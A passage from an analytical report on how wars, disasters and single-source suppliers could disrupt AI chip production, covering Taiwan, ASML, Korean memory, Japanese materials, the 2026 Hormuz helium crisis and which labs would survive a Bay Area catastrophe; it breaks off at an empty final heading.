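A war would also reduce the money available for AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Investors might well stop funding new data centers during such a crisis, although governments at war might spend more on AI.

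### How long recovery would take

Estimates of how long it would take to recover from the loss of Taiwan range from under two years to about fifteen. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post about AI forecasting, cites both extremes.

The lower figure, 20 months, is an estimate of how long other companies would take to catch up with TSMC. The post links to a report for this estimate but doesn't explain the report's assumptions. The higher figure, perhaps 15 years, is a prediction of how long the world's chip output would be reduced to the level of the early 2000s. It comes from the introduction to a 2022 podcast discussion with two specialists in chip policy.

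Other estimates fall between them. Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough fabs to replace Taiwan's production, on optimistic assumptions about tools, permits and workers. An expert quoted by Tom's Hardware warned that one well-placed Chinese missile could stop the supply of new iPhones for three years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect an invasion would typically reduce TSMC's output for AI "for many years".

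| Estimate | What would take this long |
| --- | --- |
| 20 months | other companies catch up with TSMC |
| 2 to 5 years | the US and its allies build fabs to replace Taiwan's output |
| 3 years | new iPhones become available again after a missile strike |
| about 15 years | the world rebuilds the whole Taiwanese chip industry, including suppliers and know-how |

These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. A competitor can match TSMC's technology long before it can match TSMC's volume. Samsung and Intel already make advanced chips, so a 20-month technology lag is believable. Building enough fabs to replace TSMC's output is a much bigger job, and Wei says a single new fab takes two to three years.

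The 15-year estimate also assumes much greater losses, including Taiwan's many suppliers of materials and parts. On this view, even Samsung's and Intel's fabs could not run without those suppliers. The estimate further assumes that the rest of the world would have to relearn what TSMC's engineers know.

The fifteen-year estimate is probably far too pessimistic for AI chips. Most of the world's chip factories are outside Taiwan, so output could fall to early-2000s levels only if most of those also stopped for lack of Taiwanese inputs. Some surely would at first, but companies elsewhere would have a strong incentive to supply those inputs, and few should take more than a decade to replace. The estimate is also given without a calculation and predates TSMC's chip production in Arizona.

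Replacing most of the volume would probably take longer than twenty months. Martin and colleagues estimated two to five years, but TSMC's quarterly revenue has more than doubled since they finished their research in August 2022, so there is now more output to replace. AI companies could get chips before the rest of the economy recovers by outbidding phone makers for the advanced chips that fabs outside Taiwan can still make. Smartphones account for 22% of TSMC's revenue, and AI labs need chips more urgently than consumers need new phones. A reasonable guess is that some supply of AI chips would return within a year or two and most of it within two to five.

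### Arizona, Samsung, Intel and China

TSMC's own plants abroad are the most obvious substitute. In July 2026, the company added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The new money will pay for at least four more fabs, counting packaging plants. Wei said there was no firm schedule because the pace would depend on the market.

The Arizona plant already makes chips for Nvidia and others on a 4-nanometer process, a version of the 5-nanometer one. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that in early 2026 these chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing. The plant is therefore a weak backup for the factories in Taiwan. In June, TSMC signed a ten-year deal with the packaging company Amkor to expand advanced packaging in the United States, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted in 2025 that the country would achieve any meaningful independence from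 Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

TSMC is also building 13 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan. Of its three new 3-nanometer fabs, one is in Taiwan, one in Arizona and one in Japan. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity on the island, as Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reports. He has a political interest in saying so, but TSMC's plans support his claim. In 2025, when the Arizona plan stood at $165 billion, Wei expected about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips to be in Arizona once the plan was complete. The extra $100 billion may raise that share, but most of the capacity would probably still be in Taiwan.

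A partial backup would still be very useful. If Arizona could make and package a fifth of the world's AI chips on its own, the loss of Taiwan would cut production by about 80% instead of nearly 100%. New fabs could also open sooner, because they could copy the surviving plant's working process and its staff could train their workers.

TSMC still develops its processes in Taiwan. Wei says a new generation of technology now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high-volume production. Fabs in Arizona could keep making existing kinds of chips without the research center in Hsinchu, but they might have to wait years longer for the next generation.

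Samsung and Intel are the other main candidates. Neither could start making Nvidia's chips right away, because each manufacturing process has its own design rules. Engineers would have to redesign the chip, make test versions and then raise the yield, the share of chips that work. Wei says that changing manufacturers takes about five years. He has a strong incentive to exaggerate this to analysts who ask about competitors, and customers would surely hurry if TSMC had disappeared. But Stratechery, a technology business newsletter which has no such incentive, also writes that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years.

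That delay is a good reason to adapt chip designs for a second manufacturer before a disaster. A company that already had a version of its accelerator working at Samsung or Intel could increase production there as soon as capacity became available. Few companies want to pay for this, because the second manufacturer's process may be worse and its service less reliable. Stratechery argues that fear of war will not change their minds, but the current chip shortage might. Some American companies are reportedly already talking to Samsung and Intel.

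Intel could help with packaging sooner, and every accelerator it packages in peacetime makes the supply a little less dependent on Taiwan. Its EMIB-T technology is an alternative to CoWoS, and Wei said he would welcome it because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC.

Chinese fabs would be a substitute mainly for China. In a war over Taiwan, American labs could not buy Chinese chips. Chinese fabs also lack EUV machines, which Western governments don't let ASML sell to them. A Japanese media report put them three years behind TSMC, while Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, thought the gap might exceed ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC*. Both estimates were made nearly two years ago or earlier.

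Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's. The post on Taiwan war timelines presents this as less certain, since China also gets much of its computing power from chips made in Taiwan and would lose access to American ones. The United States would still have Intel, TSMC's Arizona plant and far more installed chips than China.

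### What a year without Taiwan's chips would cost

The number of AI chips in the world is growing so fast that losing a year's production would cost most of a year's growth in compute. Suppose the world's AI compute would normally triple in a year. For every chip in use at the start, factories would add two. If 90% of those new chips never arrive, the stock grows by only 0.2, to 1.2 times its original size. At the normal rate, that much growth takes

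ln(1.2) / ln(3) ≈ 0.17 years

or about two months. The world therefore ends the year about ten months behind.

The same calculation works for smaller losses. If a share *f* of the year's new chips is missing and the stock would normally grow *g*-fold, the stock grows by a factor of 1 + (1 − *f*)(*g* − 1), and the delay in years is

*d* = 1 − ln(1 + (1 − *f*)(*g* − 1)) / ln(*g*)

| Share of a year's new chips lost | Delay, *g* = 3 | Delay, *g* = 2.6 |
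| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 3.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 75% | 7.6 months | 7.8 months |
| 90% | 10.0 months | 10.1 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 12 months |

The first row might represent an earthquake beneath Tainan. If the fabs there made 80% of the world's AI processors and were shut down for six months, the world would lose 40% of a year's production and fall about three and a half months behind.

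If the surviving plants stay at the same low output for a second year, the stock reaches only 1.4 times its original size instead of nine times, which leaves the world about 20 months behind. If those plants triple their output in the second year, the delay is still nearly 18 months.

By comparison, destroying half of the world's AI chips would set compute back by less than eight months, and that delay would shrink as new chips arrived.

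These are delays to the growth of compute. AI progress might be delayed less, because researchers would keep improving their software on the chips they had. The effect would also take some months to appear, because some accelerators would already be on their way to data centers or waiting there for power when production stopped. Labs might keep old chips running longer than planned.

### Whether dependence on Taiwan invites an attack

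For years, many people in Taiwan and elsewhere have believed that the island's chips protect it, because China needs them and the United States has a strong reason to defend the factories that make them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that AI may be turning this "silicon shield" into a danger to Taiwan. American export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, so China now has less to lose if the factories stop. If China's leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, they might see an attack on Taiwan as the best way to prevent it.

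Stratechery argues that AI depends on a few buildings that Chinese missiles could easily destroy, even without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI that brought an overwhelming military advantage, it argues, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC. It therefore recommends letting China buy Nvidia's chips and order its own from TSMC, so that China too would suffer from an attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

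*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the leading factor in China's moves against Taiwan, and China's military invaded and seized TSMC's fabs. This shows that players readily think of invading Taiwan for its fabs, but it is weak evidence about real governments, because people who sign up for a game about AI are likely to think AI is very important.

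Existing chips weaken the argument, because destroying TSMC would not remove them from American data centers. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If an attack slowed the growth of American compute to 20% a year while China kept tripling its own each year with domestic chips, China would still need a little over two years to catch up. In reality it would take longer, because Chinese fabs could not increase production that quickly. An attack would therefore do little to stop an American project that was only months from a breakthrough. To make much difference, China would have to attack years earlier, when its leaders would be much less certain that AI was worth a war.

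Chinese leaders also have other reasons to wait. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention a fragile economy, doubts about whether the military is ready, and the possibility that Beijing considers American talk of superintelligence overblown. They stress that Taiwan's status is above all a political question for China. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times, quoted by Fortune, similarly argues that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry. If so, the chips are not the main reason China would invade, and Taiwan can't rely on them to prevent an invasion.

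Moving chip production to Arizona could raise or lower the risk of an attack on Taiwan. Once the United States can make enough chips at home, an attack will do less to slow American AI, so China will have less reason to attack for that purpose. But a Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI would have reason to act before the new fabs opened. Some people in Taiwan also fear that the United States will lose interest in defending the island once it no longer needs the chips. Martin and colleagues expect the opposite, because the United States and its allies could then come to Taiwan's aid without risking their own supply.

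## Single-source suppliers outside Taiwan

New fabs in Arizona will make AI less dependent on Taiwan, but they will still need lithography machines from the Netherlands, memory from South Korea and materials from Japan. For some of these inputs, one company or even one site supplies nearly the whole world. Losing such a site could delay chip production in Taiwan and Arizona at the same time.

### Why a small supplier can stop a large industry

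A supplier is critical if its customers can't do without its product, can't soon replace it with anything else, and can't get much of it from another place. The price of the product hardly matters. If every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each input, a factory can make only as much as its scarcest input allows:

output = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …, *x*ₙ/*a*ₙ)

Here *x* is the available amount of an input and *a* is the amount each unit of output requires. Suppose an insulating film accounts for 0.1% of the cost of an AI accelerator. If 90% of the film disappears and nothing replaces it, production of accelerators falls by 90%. Economists often estimate the effect of a small shock from the affected industry's share of sales, a rule called Hulten's theorem. That rule would understate this loss about a thousandfold.

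Losing a sole supplier does little harm if its customers can manage without the product. In March 2011, the earthquake in Japan closed the only plant in the world that made Xirallic, a glittering pigment for car paint. Ford told its dealers to stop ordering some models in "tuxedo black" and sold cars in other colors.

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) measured how far such losses usually spread. It used the disclosures American companies must make about their largest customers to compare companies whose suppliers had been in the path of a major hurricane, flood or other disaster with companies whose suppliers had escaped. The affected suppliers typically provided a small share of their customers' inputs, yet the customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Each dollar of sales that a supplier lost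 led to about $2.40 in lost sales for its customers.

Nearly all the damage came from suppliers of specialized products, such as companies with many patents or high research spending. Customers of generic suppliers bought elsewhere. When a specialized supplier was disrupted, its customers' other suppliers also lost sales, because a company that can't get one part stops ordering the rest. If South Korea stopped supplying memory, for example, TSMC would soon have processors it couldn't turn into accelerators.

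*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) covers a single, much larger disaster, the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan. It uses records of who buys from whom among roughly a million Japanese firms. The four prefectures hit hardest produced less than 5% of the country's output, but firms elsewhere in Japan grew 3 to 4 percentage points more slowly if they had a supplier there, and about 3 points more slowly if they had a customer there. The harm also reached customers of customers, though it was smaller. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth over the following year by 0.47 percentage points.

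Both studies suggest that most companies work around a missing supplier, though with some losses. But the studies average over thousands of ordinary firms, and suppliers to advanced chipmakers are far more specialized than most.

### EUV machines and their mirrors

ASML assembles all of the world's EUV lithography machines in Veldhoven, in the southern Netherlands. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and some of the most important also have only one supplier. Zeiss makes the mirrors in Oberkochen, in southern Germany. They must be smooth to within less than an atom's width, and a set takes many months to make. Trumpf makes the lasers near Stuttgart, and ASML builds the light sources in San Diego.

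Veldhoven and Oberkochen have little risk of serious earthquakes, and neither is on a coast. A fire, sabotage or a war in Europe would be more likely to cause a long stoppage. ASML had a small fire in January 2022 at its Berlin factory, in an area that made clamps for holding wafers inside EUV machines. The company found ways to avoid a significant effect on that year's output.

If ASML's factory in Veldhoven burned down, the world's fabs would keep making chips with the machines they already had. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 and had sold somewhat more than 300 in total by year's end. At that rate, a year without new machines would leave chipmakers with about 14% fewer than they would otherwise have had, and three years with about a third fewer. AI companies could make up much of the shortfall by outbidding phone makers for the output of the existing machines.

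This estimate assumes that the installed machines keep running. They need spare parts and regular maintenance by ASML's engineers, many of whom work near the customers' fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Those engineers would survive a disaster in Veldhoven, but stocks of some parts might not last long. Rebuilding Zeiss's mirror production could also take several years, since few people know how to do the work and much of the measuring equipment is custom-made.

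### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so the failure of any one would not end the supply. But Samsung and SK hynix, which together sold about four-fifths of it in 2025, make it mainly in South Korea. Micron, the American producer, relies mostly on plants in Japan and Taiwan.

War is the main danger in South Korea, which has few large earthquakes. Samsung's plants in Pyeongtaek and SK hynix's in Icheon are within 75 miles of the North Korean border, well within range of the North's rockets.

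Suppose a war stopped Korean production for a year and cut the world's supply of new AI accelerators by 80%. If AI compute would normally have tripled in that year, it would grow only 1.4-fold, leaving the world about eight months behind. That is almost as bad as losing Taiwan for the same period. Micron could convert some of its ordinary memory lines to high-bandwidth memory, but new lines need months of adjustment before most of their chips work, and accelerator companies have to test the memory before they use it.

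### Japanese materials and American quartz

Japan's role is less visible because its companies mostly sell materials. Ajinomoto makes more than 90% of the insulating film that separates layers of wiring in the base of a high-performance processor. It produces the film in Kawasaki, next to Tokyo, and in the inland prefecture of Gunma. Another Japanese company, Sekisui Chemical, sells a rival film but has a small share of the market. Switching to Sekisui's film would require testing the whole base again.

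Most of the special glass cloth that keeps these bases from warping in the heat comes from Nitto Boseki, which makes it mainly in Fukushima. Several Japanese firms together produce about 90% of the light-sensitive chemicals for EUV lithography, but their plants are in different places, so one earthquake would be unlikely to stop them all.

A government could cut off these materials more thoroughly than an earthquake could. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean companies used their stockpiles, bought materials from Japanese-owned plants abroad, and developed some supplies at home, and no large fab closed.

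Even further up the supply chain is the high-purity quartz from Spruce Pine, a town of about 2,000 people in North Carolina. Wafers are cut from large silicon crystals, which wafer companies grow from molten silicon in quartz bowls. Impurities in the bowl would spoil the crystal. Spruce Pine supplies an estimated 70% to 90% of the purest quartz, and two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, produce all of the town's supply.

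### Four earlier shocks

Disasters have tested several such suppliers.

| Disaster | Product | Share of world supply affected | Time to recover | Effect on buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sumitomo Chemical plant fire, Japan, July 1993 | resin for sealing chips in their packages | about 60% | several months | memory prices roughly doubled for a time |
| Earthquake and tsunami, Japan, March 2011 | silicon wafers | about 25% | up to four months | stocks prevented most of the expected shortage |
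| Floods, Thailand, October 2011 | hard disks | about 40% | six months or more | shipments fell almost 30% in a quarter |
| Hurricane Helene, North Carolina, September 2024 | high-purity quartz | 70–90% | two weeks to a partial restart | no known loss of chip production |

The storm at Spruce Pine affected a larger share of supply than the other disasters did, but it caused the least harm. About two feet of rain cut off the town's roads, railway and power, but the mines suffered only minor damage. Sibelco restarted within about two weeks, before the companies its customers supply could run short.

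A rough formula shows why this was enough. Suppose a disaster cuts off a share *s* of a buyer's supply. The buyer has enough stock for *m* months of normal use, and can make up a share *r* of normal use by buying elsewhere or using less. The stock then lasts

*T* = *m* / (*s* − *r*) months

If *r* is at least as large as *s*, the buyer never runs out. A wafer company that lost 80% of its quartz and had one month's stock could keep operating for more than five weeks without finding another source.

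Hard disk makers had much less time. With three weeks of stock and a 30% loss of supply, buyers would run short after ten weeks. Western Digital, whose Thai factories had flooded, took far longer than that to recover. In December 2011, Intel cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by $1 billion because computer makers who couldn't get disks had stopped ordering processors. Disk prices stayed high well into 2012.

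Prices can jump without a real shortage, as they did after the 1993 fire at Sumitomo's resin plant. Memory prices rose within days, while chip companies still had resin. Rival producers then increased their output, and Sumitomo was making resin again before the end of the year.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The war with Iran that led to the strikes on Amazon's data centers also tested the chip industry's supplies for longer than any other recent event. The war began on February 28, 2026, according to Bond, a lawyer who advises natural resources companies. Iran soon closed the Strait of Hormuz, and in March it struck Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest export hub for liquefied natural gas. Plants there also separate helium from the gas, and Qatar had been producing about a third of the world's helium.

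*Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that Qatar supplied 34% of Taiwan's liquefied gas in 2025, enough for about 16% of the island's electricity. Qatar also supplied about 86% of Taiwan's helium, which fabs use for cooling and detecting leaks. Its share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, which are mostly helium, had been only 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

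No other gas can replace helium in chipmaking at a reasonable price. A physicist told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). By mid-March, Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026) was reporting that Taiwan would struggle to get enough natural gas and helium unless the war ended quickly.

The gas was the more urgent problem, because Taiwan stores little of it. Suppliers redirected cargoes from the United States and Australia, including some bound for Japan and South Korea. Simorre reports that Japan and South Korea apparently cooperated, partly because they too wanted Taiwan to keep making chips. By early April, Taiwan's government said it had secured gas for April and May. It also asked a coal-fired plant to generate more power.

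Taiwan's economy ministry expected the state energy company CPC to pay about $6.5 billion extra for oil and gas by June or July. That is about a sixth of TSMC's second-quarter revenue, so the country had good reason to pay. The government had the public energy companies absorb most of the cost rather than pass it on through electricity prices, so taxpayers in effect helped shield the fabs.

Helium users had a little more time because the market was in surplus when the war began, according to Scientific American. DW reported that cargoes take several weeks to reach Asia from Qatar, so ships already at sea kept arriving. But liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days in its containers (Fortune, 2026), so a Taiwanese chipmaker that relied on such containers and found no other supply would have run short within about two months.

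TSMC did find replacements. In April, its finance chief said the company had suppliers in different regions and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect (ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026)). Air Liquide, one of its main suppliers, planned to draw on underground storage in Europe. Its German cavern can hold close to a year's worth of the company's needs.

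An earlier helium shortage had also led TSMC to expand recycling. Simorre reports recovery rates of up to 80% or 90%. A fab that recovers 80% of its helium needs to buy only a fifth as much as it would without recycling, and a tenth as much at 90%.

By July, the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026) in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. It had supplied only about 4% of Taiwan's helium the year before. This is a surprisingly fast change for a gas that needs special containers. Other producers were restricting exports over the same period. Russia imposed export controls in April, and China temporarily banned exports on July 10, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*.

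TSMC's revenue rose 12.0% in the second quarter and was 36.0% higher than a year earlier (TSMC (2026)). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the chips TSMC sold in the spring had entered production before the war.

The third quarter was a better test, and TSMC's revenue grew another 16.2% in US dollars, to $46.7 billion, more than it had forecast in July. The company expected $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). The gross margin slipped, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to the new 2-nanometer process. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it also depends on prices and on which chips TSMC sells. Still, TSMC could hardly have beaten its forecast if a lack of helium or electricity had stopped many of its machines.

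The crisis continued after the April ceasefire. Qatar brought an empty gas tanker back into the Persian Gulf in June, but on July 7 an attack hit one of its tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. No Qatari gas passed through again until late July (The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026)). In September, Qatar extended its suspension of some deliveries into November and early December. By November 10, loadings had recovered to only about half their prewar level (gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026)). Exports for all of November were projected at 3.3 million tonnes (Rahman's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026)). Some tankers were switching off their tracking systems to make the trip.

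The strikes destroyed about 17% of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas and cut its helium exports by about 14%. QatarEnergy, the state producer, expects repairs to take three to five years.

Helium prices had nearly doubled in some cases by spring, and CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* reported in October that spot prices were tripling. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) in March had expected the first months to be the worst, while suppliers rerouted their containers. The later price increases suggest this was too optimistic. In late October, the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, two years after the government had finished selling its helium reserve (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

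Even so, a chemist whom Marketplace interviewed in November had not heard of any company closing a plant. The shortage seems to have slowed AI progress little or not at all. The main change is that chipmakers now depend heavily on the United States for helium, which Wang (2026) warned about in July in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. A hurricane on the Texas coast, where the gas company Linde has a huge storage cavern, could now affect Taiwan's fabs more than it would have a year ago.

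The Hormuz crisis was also a less severe test than a blockade of Taiwan would be. Ships could still reach the island from everywhere except the Gulf, while a blockade would stop the American and Australian replacements as well as the Qatari supplies.

### Who gets the last of the supply

In a shortage, the buyer who loses most by going without will usually pay most. Suppose helium accounts for 0.1% of the cost of an advanced wafer. If its price triples, the wafer costs 0.2% more, which TSMC would barely notice, but the same increase may put a company that sells party balloons out of business.

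Simorre found that Taiwanese companies making older, cheaper chips often had no equipment to recycle helium and were already facing longer delivery times and lower margins in April. Polar Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers, one of which has restricted its deliveries. Industry insiders told Simorre that a long crisis could lead manufacturers to serve their most valuable customers first, leaving too few chips for cars and consumer electronics.

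AI accelerators have some of the highest margins in the industry, so AI companies would probably be among the first supplied in a shortage, as they already are with memory. Analysts at the bank UBS, cited by ARY News, said in April that the AI boom had caused a shortage of memory chips, raising prices and weakening consumer demand. Governments may also favor AI chips for political reasons, as Japan and South Korea seem to have done when they let Taiwan have their gas.

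Priority helps only if there are other buyers to take supplies from. Helium has many other buyers, but almost all high-bandwidth memory already goes into AI accelerators.

| Input | What would cushion a loss | What AI companies could take from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helium from Qatar | recycling, caverns, producers in several countries | supplies for balloons and other low-value uses |
| Quartz from Spruce Pine | stocks of quartz, finished bowls and wafers | some of the solar industry's supply |
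| Ajinomoto's film | two production sites, limited stocks | film for personal computers and ordinary servers |
| EUV machines from ASML | more than 300 machines already sold | capacity that now makes phone chips |
| Memory from South Korea | Micron's plants, small stocks | very little high-bandwidth memory, but some ordinary memory lines |

South Korea's memory plants therefore look like the weakest point outside Taiwan. A war could stop both Korean producers at once, their plants would take years to replace, and AI companies are using new memory about as fast as it arrives. Ajinomoto's film is a smaller worry because a chemical plant is much quicker to rebuild than a fab, though a severe earthquake near Tokyo might stop one of the company's sites. Stockpiling the film would also cost little compared with the accelerators that need it. Nvidia or TSMC could probably buy several months' supply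 with a day's revenue, but the film needs cold storage and eventually expires.

It is hard for a company to stockpile an input it doesn't know it needs, and Bond points out that a company may depend on an input it has never bought itself. An AI lab, for example, buys computing time from a cloud company, which buys servers containing Nvidia's accelerators. TSMC makes those accelerators on wafers cut from silicon crystals, which are grown in bowls made of North Carolina quartz.

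## What would survive elsewhere: papers, open weights and other labs

Nobody could soon replace ASML or the Korean memory makers, but many organizations outside the Bay Area can train a good AI model. Suppose a catastrophe removed OpenAI, Anthropic, the AI researchers at Meta and Google in California, and every other lab in the region. An earthquake would not do this, but the extreme case helps show how much of frontier AI exists elsewhere.

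### Published research

The basic ideas behind today's models are public. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture that nearly all large language models use. In 2020, OpenAI published scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more training compute. Any competent lab can build on both. Much of the newer research comes from outside the United States. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as reporting that China accounts for 41% of top AI papers.

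The frontier labs now publish much less of what a competitor would need. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, architecture and training data mix. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld all of these and the training method, citing competition and safety. While GPT-4 was still the best model, a guest on the podcast ChinaTalk already called the field "closed-door research". In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying its most strategic papers on generative AI by six months. Outsiders can't count what the labs don't publish, so nobody knows how large the decline is.

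Even a paper that doesn't explain how a system was built can save other labs a lot of time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, several other labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that a reasoning model was possible surely helped them.

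Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much a company's private methods matter. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log(*c*) + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and *c* is its training compute. *δ* represents progress that all developers shared in a given period, *ν* is a company's lasting advantage (its "secret sauce"), and *ε* is whatever is specific to the model.

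For the best models, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Private methods mattered more for small models, where some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

These results suggest that a surviving lab with enough chips could get close to the frontier without Anthropic's or OpenAI's secrets. But the data end in March 2025, and Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's records, believes better algorithms have contributed more than compute in recent years. If so, the secrets matter more now than they did for the models Mertens and colleagues studied.

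### Open weights

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, a description of its architecture, the tokenizer that splits text into units the model can read, and enough code to run it.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and the computers to run it can keep using the model after its maker is gone. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own cloud servers, so the test did not depend on Z.ai still being in business. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the center reproduced the company's scores on two benchmarks.

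Other labs can also train an open model further. The best open model today, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Some people in the industry told the blogger aiproem that most Chinese labs keep up this way, with DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, supplying a nearly frontier-level base model and the other labs adding their own final training (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*). A podcast summary on Brapodd similarly describes DeepSeek's releases as shared research and development for the whole field.

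Building a successor model from scratch takes much more than the weights. An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data, the training code, records of failed experiments and the tacit knowledge of the people who trained the model. Within days of DeepSeek releasing its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, engineers at the AI company Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct the missing data and code.

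A few developers do publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released the data, code and checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models, so a complete recipe for a modern language model would survive. But the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The Olmo 3 recipe may fail for a model nearly ninety times as large.

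The supply of new open models also depends on companies' willingness to give them away. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Alibaba have moved toward closed models, while Baidu moved toward open ones after R1. Openness appeals to a company that is behind because it brings users and attention. If Moonshot had the best model, it might well stop publishing the weights.

### Labs in other places

Google DeepMind in London would probably be the strongest surviving lab. Google was widely thought to have fallen behind, but the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) observes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that it rejoined the leaders in October with Gemini 4 Argon. But many of the people who build Gemini work in California, so the London office would have to rebuild part of the team.

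| Place | Labs | What they have | What they lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London | Google DeepMind | experience at the frontier, Google's own AI chips | colleagues in California |
| Seattle area | Amazon, Microsoft | money and huge data centers | a record of leading models |
| Paris | Mistral | experience training large models | money and compute |
| Hangzhou | DeepSeek, Alibaba | efficient methods, strong open models | enough advanced chips |
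| Beijing | Moonshot, Z.ai | the best open-weight models | enough advanced chips |

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports that a Mistral model got a perfect score on one stage of the *CTI-REALM* benchmark, as did models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. The benchmark tests how well models turn reports about cyberattacks into rules for detecting them. A result on such a narrow task is weak evidence about whether Mistral could lead the field.

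There are many Chinese labs, but most have little money by American standards. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and the Shanghai lab MiniMax combined. Z.ai's revenue that year was $105 million. Investors would probably give the Chinese labs much more money if the leading American labs disappeared, and they have already raised Z.ai's market value from $7 billion in January to about $65 billion in July.

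New labs can also catch up quickly when strong models already exist. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), says that some Chinese companies started building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took just six months to roughly match the best open models.

### What the missing companies would leave behind

OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in cities such as Seattle, New York, London and Zurich. Researchers there know their company's code and current projects, so they could continue its work much sooner than outsiders. But they are a minority of the staff and may not include the people who have led the largest training runs.

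Finished models on cloud servers elsewhere would also survive, but hosting a model does not give a cloud provider the right to train it further. Microsoft is in a better position than most because a 2025 agreement gives it rights to OpenAI's models through 2032. Backups of unreleased models, training code and experiment records would help only if someone outside California could unlock them. A lab could check this by asking its London office to restart a training run from the backups without help from San Francisco.

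The data centers in Tennessee, Indiana and Texas would be the most valuable thing left. Their owners would need new tenants and could rent to surviving labs that wanted chips. American export controls would probably keep Chinese labs from using these data centers, so most of the computing power would go to Amazon, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and whatever remained of the labs hit by the catastrophe. These organizations might therefore get back to the frontier before Chinese labs that have better models today.

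### How many months behind the others are

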